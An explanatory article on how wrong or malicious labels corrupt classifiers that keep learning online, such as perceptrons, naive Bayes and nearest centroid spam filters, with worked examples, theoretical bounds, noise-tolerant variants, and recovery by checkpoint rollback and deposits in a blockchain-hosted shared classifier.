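# Data poisoning of classifiers that learn online, and recovery by restoring earlier checkpoints

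## Classifiers that keep learning after release, and how their training data is corrupted

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. People usually build one by supervised learning. They collect labelled examples, each an input paired with the class somebody judged correct, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the classifier's parameters (the numbers it stores) until its predictions mostly match the labels. Most classifiers stop changing after release. Others keep learning from examples supplied by users or outsiders, who can also supply wrong labels. Enough wrong labels make the classifier worse. Operators can respond by restoring an earlier copy when accuracy falls, by testing or filtering updates before the classifier learns from them, or by retraining on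 examples that someone has checked.

### Training once and learning online

In batch learning, an operator gathers the whole training set, trains the model once and releases it. When new data arrive, the operator often has to train again from scratch. An online learner instead updates itself on each new labelled example, or small batch, as it arrives. *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the procedure with a spam filter. The filter predicts the class of an incoming message, then receives the true label. It measures its error with a loss function, whose value grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjusts its parameters before the next message.

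One reason to update a classifier online is that a single update takes far less computation than a full retraining. Another is drift, which is genuine change over time in the inputs or in the right labels, as when spammers start using new words or people come to see a newsletter they once wanted as a nuisance. Many learning methods assume that future data will come from the same distribution as their training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and observe that real sources of data often violate it. An online learner can follow the change as long as someone keeps supplying fresh labels.

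Users are a cheap source of those labels. In *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris and Waggoner (2019) proposed a classifier that anyone may use and help train, hosted on Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs small programs for a fee. They put a perceptron for film reviews on it, with 100 common words as features. At May 2019 prices, it cost about $4.06 to install the model and 26 cents to submit a 15-word example whose label contradicted the model's prediction. An example whose label matched the prediction cost 19 cents, because a perceptron does not change its weights when its prediction matches the label.

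All of this depends on the labels being true. In the procedure that Hoi and colleagues describe, the classifier receives the true label from the environment, which is a large assumption when the environment is a crowd of strangers.

### Four update rules

A small spam filter illustrates how online learners change. Let x = (x₁, x₂) describe a message, where x₁ is 1 if the message contains the word "prize" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for "meeting". The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Suppose the filter has seen nine spam messages, six with "prize" and one with "meeting", and ten legitimate messages, one with "prize" and six with "meeting". A user then receives a message containing both words and reports it as spam, so x = (1, 1) and y = +1.

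**Perceptron.** The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, stores one weight per feature, w = (w₁, w₂). It computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts spam if the score is above zero. When the prediction is wrong, and only then, it applies the rule

w ← w + y·x

Suppose the weights are (1, −2). The reported message scores −1, so the filter classifies it as legitimate, but its label is spam. The new weights are (1, −2) + (1, 1) = (2, −1), and the same message now scores +1.

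If a perceptron starts from zero weights, multiplying every step by a positive constant does not change which examples it gets wrong, as Orabona notes in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019). Only the sign of the score matters, and rescaling all the weights does not change it. A classical guarantee also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose some weight vector of length 1 gives every example a score with the correct sign and a size of at least γ, and no example vector is longer than R. Then a perceptron that starts from zero weights makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however long the stream runs. One message that appears under both labels breaks the first condition, so the guarantee is of little use once wrong labels enter the stream.

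A **naive Bayes** classifier stores how many messages of each class it has seen and how many of those contained each word. To score a class for a new message, it takes the class's share of all messages and multiplies it, for each word in the new message, by the share of that class's messages that contain the word. (A full version also accounts for absent words, but here both words are present.) It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within a class. Before the update, the reported message scores 9/19 × 6/9 × 1/9 ≈ 0.035 for spam and 10/19 × 1/10 × 6/10 ≈ 0.032 for legitimate mail, which makes the probability of spam about 0.53. Although the filter already favours spam, the update still raises the spam counts to ten messages, seven with "prize" and two with "meeting", and the probability rises to 0.70.

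**Nearest centroid.** Here the filter stores the average vector of each class, its centroid, and assigns a message to the class whose centroid lies closest. If c is the centroid of the labelled class and n the number of examples behind it, the update is

c ← (n·c + x) / (n + 1)

and the other class's centroid stays where it is. The spam centroid moves from (0.67, 0.11) to (0.70, 0.20). Its distance from the reported message falls from 0.95 to 0.85, while the legitimate centroid, at (0.1, 0.6), remains 0.98 away. Each new example moves the average by a share of 1/(n + 1), so a class with a long history hardly moves at all. The perceptron has no such brake: for a given message its step is as large on the millionth mistake as on the first.

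Harris (2020) compared these three classifiers under simulated attack in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, choosing them because each can learn efficiently from one example at a time.

**Online gradient descent on the logistic loss.** Hsu, Karampatziakis and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Online Learning*, treat the perceptron as the canonical case of a more general method: compute how the loss changes as each weight changes, then move the weights in the direction that lowers it. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. The update works out as

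w ← w + η · y·x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With weights (1, −2) and η = 0.5, the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73 and the weights become roughly (1.37, −1.63). The message now scores −0.27. The filter still gets it wrong, though less firmly than before. Correct predictions also cause a step, and the step shrinks as the score becomes more confidently right. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study this rule with an added penalty on large weights and note that the learning rate typically falls over time.

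The rules also differ in how much the order of examples matters. Counts and averages don't depend on the order. In the perceptron and gradient descent, each step depends on the current weights, so one early example can change the effect of every later one.

### Poisoning and evasion

In data poisoning, an attacker supplies or alters training examples to make the trained model behave worse. These are called poisoned examples. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input, for instance by misspelling the words that a spam filter looks for. Barreno and colleagues call poisoning attacks causative and evasion attacks exploratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes nearly the same distinction between attacks at training time and attacks at deployment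 time.

Evasion does not damage the model, so restoring an earlier copy does not help against it. Poisoning, however, changes the stored parameters, and the resulting errors affect every later user until somebody repairs or replaces the model.

An online learner trains while it is in use, so the two stages overlap. Suppose a spam filter labels every message legitimate unless a user reports it. A spam message that evades the filter and goes unreported then becomes a wrongly labelled training example. Barreno and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, in which a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the same words rearranged into a harmless message. A filter that considers only individual words cannot tell the two messages apart, and if it trains on the harmless one before the advertisement arrives, it lets the advertisement through.

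### What attackers control, know and want

The simplest attacker controls only labels. Label flipping gives an unchanged input the wrong class label, as when the hostile contributor in Harris's simulations submits every example with the opposite of its recorded label. Other attackers create both the input and its label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker chooses the input but someone else labels it. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware, where attackers can upload files to a shared security service but antivirus tools assign the labels. Barreno and colleagues show how even correct labels can cause harm, describing spam padded with ordinary words. A recipient correctly marks it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

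In linear classifiers, changing an example's label can have the same effect as changing its input. The perceptron rule uses the example only through the product y·x, so flipping the label moves the weights exactly as replacing x with −x would. Wang and Chaudhuri use the same symmetry in gradient descent to simplify their attack by changing only the inputs. This works because their setting allows every feature to range from −1 to 1. In a filter whose features record whether a word is present, no message corresponds to −x, so an attacker who wants that effect must control the label.

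An attack also depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues treat this fraction as a central limit on any attack, while Wang and Chaudhuri let their attacker alter at most K examples in a stream. A contributor to a public classifier can usually add examples but cannot alter other people's.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the model and its settings, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Label flipping needs hardly any knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to lower accuracy in general. If a model is on a public blockchain, anyone can inspect its parameters and past training examples, and so has much of the knowledge of a white-box attacker. Wang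 and Chaudhuri go further and assume an attacker who knows the entire stream in order, including examples that have yet to arrive. Someone attacking a live system is unlikely to know this, so their results are better read as showing what a very well-informed attacker could do.

Attacks also differ in their aims. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on inputs in general, while a targeted attack aims to cause errors only on particular inputs, such as by blocking one competitor's messages. Barreno and colleagues regard these as the ends of a spectrum. They also distinguish attacks by the type of error they cause. Integrity attacks let harmful inputs through, while availability attacks make the classifier reject harmless ones. Combined with the distinctions between causative and exploratory attacks and between targeted and indiscriminate ones, this gives eight classes of attack.

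The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses some of the same words differently from Barreno and colleagues. In the NIST taxonomy, availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which is roughly what Barreno and colleagues would call indiscriminate, and targeted poisoning counts as an integrity violation. The terms "indiscriminate" and "targeted" are less likely to be confused.

An attacker of an online learner may also care about when the errors occur. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish a semi-online setting, where only the classifier at the end of the stream matters, from a fully online one, where the attacker wants to increase the total errors over the whole stream. The fully online setting is closer to a filter that people use every day.

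Some wrong labels come from people who mean no harm. Harris and Waggoner give the example of the review "The movie is okay", which can only be labeled happy or sad. An honest mistake changes the weights as much as a malicious one, because motive is not an input to the update rules.

### Terms for detection and recovery

A held-out set is labelled examples that the operator keeps out of training and uses to measure accuracy. Harris recommends that contributors watch accuracy on such a set, since a decline may mean hostile contributors have corrupted the model.

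A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment. For the two-word perceptron, it would be two numbers. Rollback means replacing the current model with an earlier checkpoint. A blockchain makes this easy because it preserves the model's history. In Harris and Waggoner's proposal, each user can go back to a version that performs well enough, perhaps judged on a private held-out set. A fork is a new line of the model that starts from an earlier checkpoint and receives its own updates. For example, a user who goes back to last month's version and continues to train it has made a fork, and other people may continue with the original.

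Vetted data are training examples whose labels a trusted person or a stated test has confirmed. Harris and Waggoner suggest that people could clean the examples a corrupted model has collected, train a new model on what is left, and perhaps open that model to public contributions. Replay is a narrower operation that retrains a model from a checkpoint on the examples recorded after it, with the bad ones removed. A perceptron has to go through all the remaining examples again, because removing one update can change which later examples it gets wrong.

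## How wrong labels change a perceptron, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest centroid classifier

A perceptron changes its weights only when its prediction disagrees with the label. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that on clean data, if a line separates the classes and every example lies at least a minimum distance, called the margin, from it, no method needs substantially fewer examples than the perceptron. But the same update rule makes the perceptron vulnerable to wrong labels. An accurate perceptron seldom disagrees with a true label and nearly always disagrees with a false one, so the more accurate it is, the larger the share of its updates that comes from poisoned examples. Nearest centroid and naive Bayes classifiers include every example in their averages and counts, where the true labels can outweigh the false ones.

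### Counting clean and poisoned updates

Suppose a perceptron classifies a share a of inputs correctly, judged by the true labels, and an attacker flips a randomly chosen share p of the labels. A clean example causes an update when the perceptron is wrong about it. As a share of all examples, such updates come at the rate

(1 − p)(1 − a)

A flipped example causes an update when the perceptron is right about the input, which happens at the rate

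p·a

With a = 0.95 and p = 0.10, every 100 examples produce an average of 4.5 clean updates and 9.5 poisoned ones. Although nine labels in ten are correct, about two updates in three push the weights the wrong way. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) likewise explain in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* that noisy points are hard to classify correctly, so they often take part in the perceptron's updates.

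Clean and poisoned updates are equally frequent when 1 − p − a + pa = pa, which simplifies to a = 1 − p, where p is the fraction of labels flipped and a is the perceptron's accuracy on the true labels. With a tenth of the labels flipped, most updates are clean below 90% accuracy and most are poisoned above it. A perfect perceptron would receive ten poisoned updates per 100 examples and no clean ones, so its weights would keep changing.

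Accuracy need not settle at 1 − p, because updates affect the weights differently. Clean updates come from inputs that the perceptron gets wrong, which tend to lie near the true boundary, where a correction adds little in the right direction. Flipped updates come mostly from ordinary inputs further out, and each subtracts more in that direction, so counting updates gives too optimistic an estimate. However, when the weights already point roughly the right way, flipped updates on typical inputs mostly shorten the weight vector, which alone changes no prediction. The shorter vector is then easier to turn the wrong way, because a step of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one.

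After the update in the earlier example, the two-word spam filter had weights (2, −1). If someone labels a message containing only "prize" as legitimate, the weights become (1, −1). A second such label makes them (0, −1), so two wrong labels are enough to stop the filter from treating "prize" as a sign of spam.

### Why random flips leave the centroid boundary in place

Adding an example to a class moves the class's centroid by the example's distance from the centroid divided by the number of examples now in the class. If a class already has 999 examples, a mislabeled example at distance 1 moves the centroid by only 0.001.

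Many false labels do add up, but random ones add up in a harmless way. Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that an attacker flips each label with probability p, whatever the message contains. Among the messages labelled spam, a share 1 − p really are spam and a share p are legitimate. If c₊ and c₋ are the true centroids of spam and legitimate mail, the filter's centroids tend towards

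c₊′ = (1 − p)c₊ + p·c₋

c₋′ = (1 − p)c₋ + p·c₊

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c₊′ − c₋′ = (1 − 2p)(c₊ − c₋), while adding them gives the same sum as before. The distance between the centroids is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2p, but their midpoint and the direction of the line between them do not change. The boundary runs through that midpoint at right angles to that line, so it does not change either. With p = 0.10, the example filter's centroids would move from (0.67, 0.11) and (0.10, 0.60) to about (0.61, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.55), and their midpoint would stay near (0.385, 0.355).

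This holds for any p below one half. At one half the centroids coincide, and above it they swap places, which reverses every prediction. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) describes a similar, more general pattern, in which accuracy under uniformly random flips stays high up to a tipping point and then falls suddenly. In finite samples, the centroids also vary by chance. Once flips have brought them closer together, the same variation tilts the boundary more, so a filter trained on flipped labels needs more examples to do equally well.

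A small change to the perceptron gives it nearly the same protection. If it updated on every example, whether or not it had predicted the label correctly, its weights would be the sum of all the products y·x. Dividing that sum by the number of examples gives the mean classifier, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) analyse in *An Average Classification Algorithm*. They prove that random label flips at any rate p below one half multiply its average weights by 1 − 2p, which doesn't change its decisions. The result doesn't require balanced classes, because the classifier's boundary passes through the origin and not through a midpoint. In the example with 4.5 clean updates against 9.5 poisoned ones, this classifier would use 90 clean examples against 10 poisoned ones. In Harris's simulations, a perceptron was much more sensitive to a hostile contributor on one data set than the other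 two classifiers were. Harris similarly suggests that this is because the perceptron gets no reinforcement from true labels that it already predicts.

Logistic regression, which online gradient descent on the logistic loss approximates, does not share the mean classifier's guarantee. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) discusses an example by Long and Servedio with three points in the plane. For any nonzero rate of random flips, the points can be arranged so that minimising the logistic loss does no better than guessing. The loss is large when a confident prediction meets a flipped label, but it barely falls as a correct prediction becomes more confident, so the correct predictions cannot offset the flipped ones. A strong enough penalty on large weights brings the solution close to the mean classifier and restores the protection.

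### Naive Bayes counts

When features are 0 or 1, naive Bayes uses the share of each class's messages that contain each word, and these shares are also the coordinates of the two centroids. If the classes are balanced, randomly flipping a fraction p < 1/2 of the labels therefore multiplies the difference between a word's two shares by the same factor, 1 − 2p. A word that is more common in spam stays more common in messages labelled spam.

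Flipped labels can still move the boundary as a whole, because naive Bayes multiplies ratios of shares and flips shrink large ratios far more than small ones. With a tenth of the labels flipped, no word can favour one class by more than (1 − p)/p, or 9 to 1, however strongly it really indicates that class. Suppose a filter has received 10,000 messages of each class. "Jackpot" appears in 200 spam messages and one legitimate one, while "agenda" and "minutes" each appear in 1,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. Counting only the words present, a message with all three has odds of 200 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 8 to 1 in favour of spam. After the flips, "jackpot" appears in about 180 messages labelled spam and 21 labelled legitimate, a ratio of 8.6. The other two each appear in 1,400 and 4,600, a ratio of 0.30. The odds are now about 0.8 to 1, so the filter lets the message through.

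This error is avoidable despite the flips. If q is the true probability that a message is spam, the probability that it is labelled spam is (1 − 2p)q + p, a formula used by van Rooyen and colleagues. This probability is on the same side of one half as q. Here q is 0.89 and the probability of a spam label is 0.81. Naive Bayes goes wrong because the messages labelled spam are now a mixture of spam and legitimate messages, and the words in that mixture are no longer independent.

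A single example can also matter more in naive Bayes than in a centroid classifier. If one more message containing "jackpot" is labeled legitimate, the word's legitimate count doubles and its ratio halves, even though the share moves by only 0.0001. The ratios of common words are much harder to shift. In practice, naive Bayes seems to tolerate noise well. Ghosh and colleagues report that it held up best when Nettleton and colleagues compared many standard learning methods on noisy training data.

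### Unbalanced flips and chosen inputs

The calculations for centroids and word counts assume balanced classes. Suppose that only 10% of messages are spam and that a random tenth of all labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 messages, 90 are spam with the right label and another 90 are legitimate messages labelled spam. Half of the messages labelled spam are therefore legitimate, so the spam centroid moves halfway towards the legitimate one, which hardly moves. The boundary shifts by about a quarter of the original distance between the centroids, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. The naive Bayes filter also overestimates the share of spam, at 18% instead of 10%.

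Flips in only one direction have a similar effect even when the classes are balanced. If a spammer gets a fifth of all spam labelled legitimate, which is a tenth of all labels, the legitimate centroid moves a sixth of the way towards the spam centroid. The spam centroid doesn't move, so the boundary shifts towards spam by a twelfth of the original distance between the centroids, and more spam gets through. The mean classifier loses its guarantee here too. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that no useful loss function is immune to every combination of flip rates that differ by class. As a partial remedy for centroid-like methods, they suggest judging classifiers by the average of their error rates on the two classes, because this kind of mixing doesn't change how classifiers rank on that measure.

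An attacker who chooses the inputs has more freedom. If a share q of the examples in a class all lie at some point z, the centroid moves toward z by q times the distance from the original centroid to z. That distance is limited when features are 0 or 1, but if a feature has no upper limit, a single extreme example can move the centroid as far as the attacker likes. In naive Bayes, the attacker can choose which words' probabilities to corrupt. A dictionary attack corrupts thousands at once by filling spam with a huge vocabulary of ordinary words.

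How much corrupted data a classifier can tolerate depends on its margin. For inputs of length at most 1, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that replacing a share p of the data with arbitrary data moves the mean classifier's weights by at most 2p. If every correctly classified clean input scores at least Γ in absolute value, those inputs stay correctly classified as long as p is below Γ/2. With a Γ of 0.1, the classifier would tolerate just under 5% arbitrary data. Real data usually include some inputs very close to the boundary, so Γ is nearly zero and the guarantee covers only a tiny share of corrupted data, though the actual damage from a larger share may still be small.

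### Mistake bounds with and without wrong labels

Block and Novikoff's classical limit of (R/γ)² mistakes has a short proof that shows where a false label does harm. *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1998) gives the proof. Let u be a vector of length 1 that gives every example a score of the right sign and at least γ in size, and let w start at zero. Each mistake adds y·x to w, which raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ. Each mistake also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the added example has length at most R and w currently scores it wrongly (or at zero). The length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, kγ ≤ R√k, so k ≤ (R/γ)².

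The first half of the argument fails for an example with a flipped label. If the example causes an update, w·u falls instead of rising, and it falls further the more clearly the example belongs to its true class.

Freund and Schapire extend the bound to data that no line separates. Each example gets a deviation, dᵢ = max(0, γ − yᵢ(u·xᵢ)), the amount by which its score under u falls short of the margin. D is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, and the number of mistakes is at most

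((R + D) / γ)²

If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, then with clean labels D is zero and the limit is 100 mistakes. If one label is flipped, on an example that u scored correctly at 0.5, the score against the false label is −0.5, the deviation is 0.6, and the limit rises to (1.6/0.1)² = 256. If the example had instead been exactly at the margin, with a score of 0.1, the deviation would have been 0.2 and the limit 144. Ten flips like the first one raise the limit to about 840. A thousand of them in a stream of 10,000 examples raise it to almost 40,000, which is no longer a useful bound because it exceeds the number of examples.

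These figures are upper limits, so one false label may cause fewer than 156 extra mistakes. The theorem also allows any choice of u and γ, and another pair might give a lower limit. The count also includes every disagreement with a false label, so some of these "mistakes" are correct predictions. Still, the growth of D explains why a perceptron can tolerate a few false labels but has no useful guarantee if they keep arriving.

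### A limit for every learner

Against an attacker who chooses examples freely, averaging is no way out either. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − p. Otherwise an adversary supplies whatever it likes, knowing the right rule, the distribution of inputs and the current state of the learner. They prove that, for nearly any kind of classifier, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε or less on every distribution of inputs unless

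p < ε / (1 + ε)

If 10% of the examples are malicious (p = 0.10), ε must exceed 1/9, so the best possible guarantee is an accuracy of just under 88.9%. To guarantee 90% accuracy, less than about 9.1% of the data can be malicious.

A simplified version of their proof uses a single stream of messages. Suppose two rules for recognising spam differ only on invoices, which make up one ninth of genuine mail. Of 100 examples, 90 are genuine, including ten correctly labelled invoices. The adversary supplies the other ten, all invoices with the opposite label. The learner now has ten invoices labelled spam and ten labelled legitimate, and it would have the same data if the other rule were true. Whichever label it chooses for invoices, under one of the two rules it is wrong about all of them, a ninth of genuine mail.

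More data or computing power cannot overcome this limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that learning is possible just below the limit but takes many examples. If the malicious share is lower than the limit by Δ, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where d measures how rich the class of possible rules is. Halving a small gap can quadruple that number. Random flips are far less harmful. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird in which efficient algorithms for some classes of rules tolerate flip rates approaching one half.

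The limit describes the worst case over all distributions, and an attacker gains less when plausible rules disagree only on rare inputs. The limit also concerns overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that this classic work leaves out attackers who want errors on particular inputs. Such an attacker could succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes.

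Valiant's adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples, much like a hostile contributor who supplies a share of a public stream but cannot change anyone else's submissions. A stronger adversary, called nasty noise, sees the whole data set before picking which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, show that this extra power makes essentially no difference for efficient algorithms that must work on every distribution of inputs. When the distribution is fixed in advance, it can make an arbitrarily large difference, assuming standard cryptography is sound. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears once under each label. The mean classifier ignores such pairs because they add x and −x to its sum, which cancel. The perceptron does not, because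 its prediction may already match one label, in which case it updates only on the other.

### Perceptrons that tolerate noise

An ordinary perceptron predicts with its latest weights, which a false label may have just changed. The voted perceptron of Freund and Schapire keeps every weight vector it has had and predicts by weighted majority, giving each vector one vote for every example it lasted before the next mistake. They also tested averaging instead of voting. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights themselves requires only one running total, and after thousands of examples one bad update barely changes the average.

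Flipped labels weaken the voting because a false label can make the perceptron replace good weights. On clean data, weights with 95% accuracy last for about 20 examples on average, and weights with 75% accuracy last for about four. With a tenth of the labels flipped, these figures fall to about seven and three, so the better weights' advantage in votes falls from five to one to about two to one. Freund and Schapire's error guarantee for voting also assumes that examples arrive independently from one distribution, which an attacker who times submissions can violate.

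Another variant updates when the prediction is wrong and also when it is right by less than a set margin. Khardon and Wachman (2007) compared these methods in *Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm*, using ten real data sets and 150 artificial ones of 600 examples each. Most of the artificial sets had randomly flipped labels. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent on artificial data with 50 features and a small natural margin. They appear to have flipped labels before splitting the data, so the test labels probably contain errors too. The last column shows roughly what a perfect classifier would score.

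| Labels flipped | Latest weights | Voted | With margin | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 81.7 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 95 |
| 10% | 77.8 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 90 |
| 15% | 71.2 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 85 |
| 25% | 59.9 | 68.0 | 70.7 | 75 |

After adjusting for the wrong test labels, the 77.8% measured at a flip rate of 10% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 85%. That is below the 90% at which clean and poisoned updates balance, which is another reason to treat the balance point as a rough guide. The margin column somewhat overstates accuracy, because Khardon and Wachman picked the best margin with hindsight. When they chose it from the training data alone, accuracy at 5% flips was 87.7%, about the same as with voting, which has no setting to choose. With 200 or 500 features, voting on its own made no difference, which may be because so many features let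 a perceptron fit nearly every label in 600 examples, including the false ones.

Khardon and Wachman were surprised that a margin helped so much, since nobody designed it for noise. One possible reason is that it adds enough clean updates to outnumber the poisoned ones. If 10% of inputs are on the correct side but within the margin, clean updates in the earlier example rise from 4.5 to 13.5, while poisoned updates rise from 9.5 to at most 10.

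Voting's gain in stability may matter as much as its gain in accuracy. On Adult, a large census data set, with no artificial flips, the latest weights after 20,000 examples averaged 76.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, while voting averaged 84.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Capping how many times one example may cause an update helped somewhat, but less than voting. The cap also works only when the learner goes over the same data repeatedly, and someone attacking a live system can submit new examples. A perceptron that updated exactly once on every example, much like the mean classifier, was not competitive, so immunity to random flips is evidently not enough to make a classifier accurate.

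A smaller step size makes no difference to a perceptron that starts from zero weights. If the perceptron starts from weights trained earlier, smaller steps make those weights last longer under attack. They slow true corrections just as much, though, so the balance of 4.5 to 9.5 stays the same and the classifier follows drift more slowly. Averaging also makes it slower to follow drift, because old weights still count after the right answers have changed.

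*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, the Perspectron, which updates its weights whether or not its prediction agrees with the label. If p is the highest flip rate it must withstand, it moves the weights in the direction y·x with strength 2(1 − p) when the prediction and label disagree, and 2p when they agree. With p = 0.10, these strengths are 1.8 and 0.2. Suppose the classifier is right about an input and 10% of labels are flipped. True labels then arrive nine times in ten and move the weights with strength 0.2, while false labels arrive once in ten and move them the opposite way with strength 1.8. These effects cancel on average, so false labels no longer drive a good classifier away from its position. The method also divides each step by the size of the current score plus γ, so a false label has less effect on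 the weights when the input is confidently classified.

The flip rate may vary between inputs as long as it never exceeds p. Given a margin γ, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned classifier disagrees with at most a fraction p + ε of the noisy labels, using a number of examples that grows roughly as 1/(γ²ε²). This guarantee covers an attacker who controls the labels of a random tenth of the messages, such as a hostile volunteer who is handed messages to label, but not one who chooses which tenth to mislabel. Under well-studied conjectures, no efficient algorithm can handle the second kind of attacker in general, and even with extra assumptions, the flip rate an algorithm is proven to tolerate can be tiny. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) proves that its method withstands adversarial flips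 for inputs that satisfy certain conditions, but only up to a rate of 1/2³², about one label in four billion.

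## The case for accepting public updates and reverting when accuracy falls

No update rule can guarantee high accuracy when an attacker controls enough of the data. One response is to accept contributions from anybody and make the damage easy to undo. Harris and Waggoner of Microsoft Research take this approach in their design for a shared classifier, which runs in a smart contract on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that those computers run exactly as written whenever somebody sends it a transaction.

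Harris and Waggoner's system has three parts. The first sets the conditions for contributing, such as a deposit, the second records each example on the blockchain, and the third holds and updates the classifier. No moderator reviews the contributions. Harris and Waggoner liken this to Wikipedia, where other people usually correct a bad edit before long. They accept that a wealthy and determined attacker could still corrupt the classifier, but respond that bad data should cost the attacker money and that users can meanwhile go back to an earlier version.

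### Every past version is a checkpoint

Most operators have to decide in advance when to save a checkpoint, and may find after an attack that the last good one is weeks old. A classifier stored on a blockchain avoids this problem because anyone with a copy of the ledger can work out the classifier's parameters as they stood after any block of transactions. Harris and Waggoner explain that a user can return to an earlier version by updating their copy of the ledger only as far as the block they want.

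Suppose a film website keeps 1,000 labelled reviews private and tests the classifier on them every week. Accuracy is 79% in the first week, 81% in the second and 68% in the third. The website can keep using the second week's weights while it investigates the drop. It needs nobody's permission, because predictions are free and run on the user's own computer. Another website with different reviews may prefer the weights from a different block. An attacker who can't see the 1,000 reviews can't design wrong labels that harm the classifier without lowering its accuracy on them, although a small test set may still miss some kinds of damage.

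A restored classifier can't follow drift unless someone trains it further. To let the public train a fork, somebody has to install the old weights in a new smart contract. Harris puts the cost of installing a perceptron for film reviews, with 1,000 words as features, at about $46 in September 2020. At the same prices, the computing charges Harris reports come to about $83 for naive Bayes and $100 for nearest centroid, which cost more because they store numbers for each class. These sums are small for a company, but a public fork is open to the same attackers as the original. Harris and Waggoner mention that the people who repair a classifier could keep the result private.

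The third option, retraining on cleaned data, is possible because the blockchain also keeps every contributed example with its label. One way to clean the data is clustering, which groups similar examples and could expose a label that differs from those around it. According to Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, the guide published with the project's code, people can "easily automatically correct" bad data this way. Harris and Waggoner are more cautious in their paper and list the recovery of corrupted models as future work.

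Keeping everything on the ledger is also expensive. Harris and Waggoner cite an estimate that uploading MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, would have cost about $65,000 in May 2019. They therefore concentrate on small classifiers and short texts. This kind of storage suits a perceptron with 1,000 weights but not a large neural network.

All of these remedies work only if somebody notices the damage. The smart contract does not restore an earlier version on its own, so a user who never tests the classifier keeps receiving predictions from the corrupted version. Harris suggests that an organisation could test public classifiers on hidden data and publish ratings. Users would have to trust that organisation, which the blockchain was partly meant to avoid, but they could choose between several such organisations.

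### Deposits that depend on the classifier's later predictions

Harris and Waggoner propose several ways to discourage bad data. The simplest awards only points and badges, while two others involve money. Their deposit scheme needs no test set because it uses the classifier's own predictions to judge contributions, so someone must train the classifier to a reasonable accuracy before releasing it.

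A contributor submits an input x with a label y and pays a deposit d, and the classifier learns from the example immediately. After a waiting time, the contributor can ask for the money back. The smart contract then checks whether the current classifier predicts y for that input. If it does, the contributor recovers the whole deposit, and the example counts as verified. If it doesn't, other contributors can report the example and claim part of the deposit, as long as they have at least one verified example of their own. In Harris's simulations, a reporter with n verified examples receives

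d × n / N

where N is the number of verified examples from all contributors together. If the deposit is 50 and the reporter supplied 30 of the 40 verified examples, the reporter receives 37.5. Contributors can't report their own examples. They could open a second account to do it, but that account would receive nothing until it had verified examples of its own, and then only a share. After a longer wait, anyone may take what remains, so that money doesn't stay locked in the contract.

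The required deposit is inversely proportional to the time since the last update. If it is 10 after an hour without updates, it is 60 after ten minutes. Submitting many updates in quick succession is therefore costly, whether they are false labels or honest corrections.

The waiting time gives other people a chance to submit the same input with the right label. Harris and Waggoner suggest a week or more, and warn that if the classifier is very sensitive, an attacker may collect a refund before anyone corrects it. In the two-word spam filter, for example, both false labels for "prize" would have passed a refund check made right after the second one.

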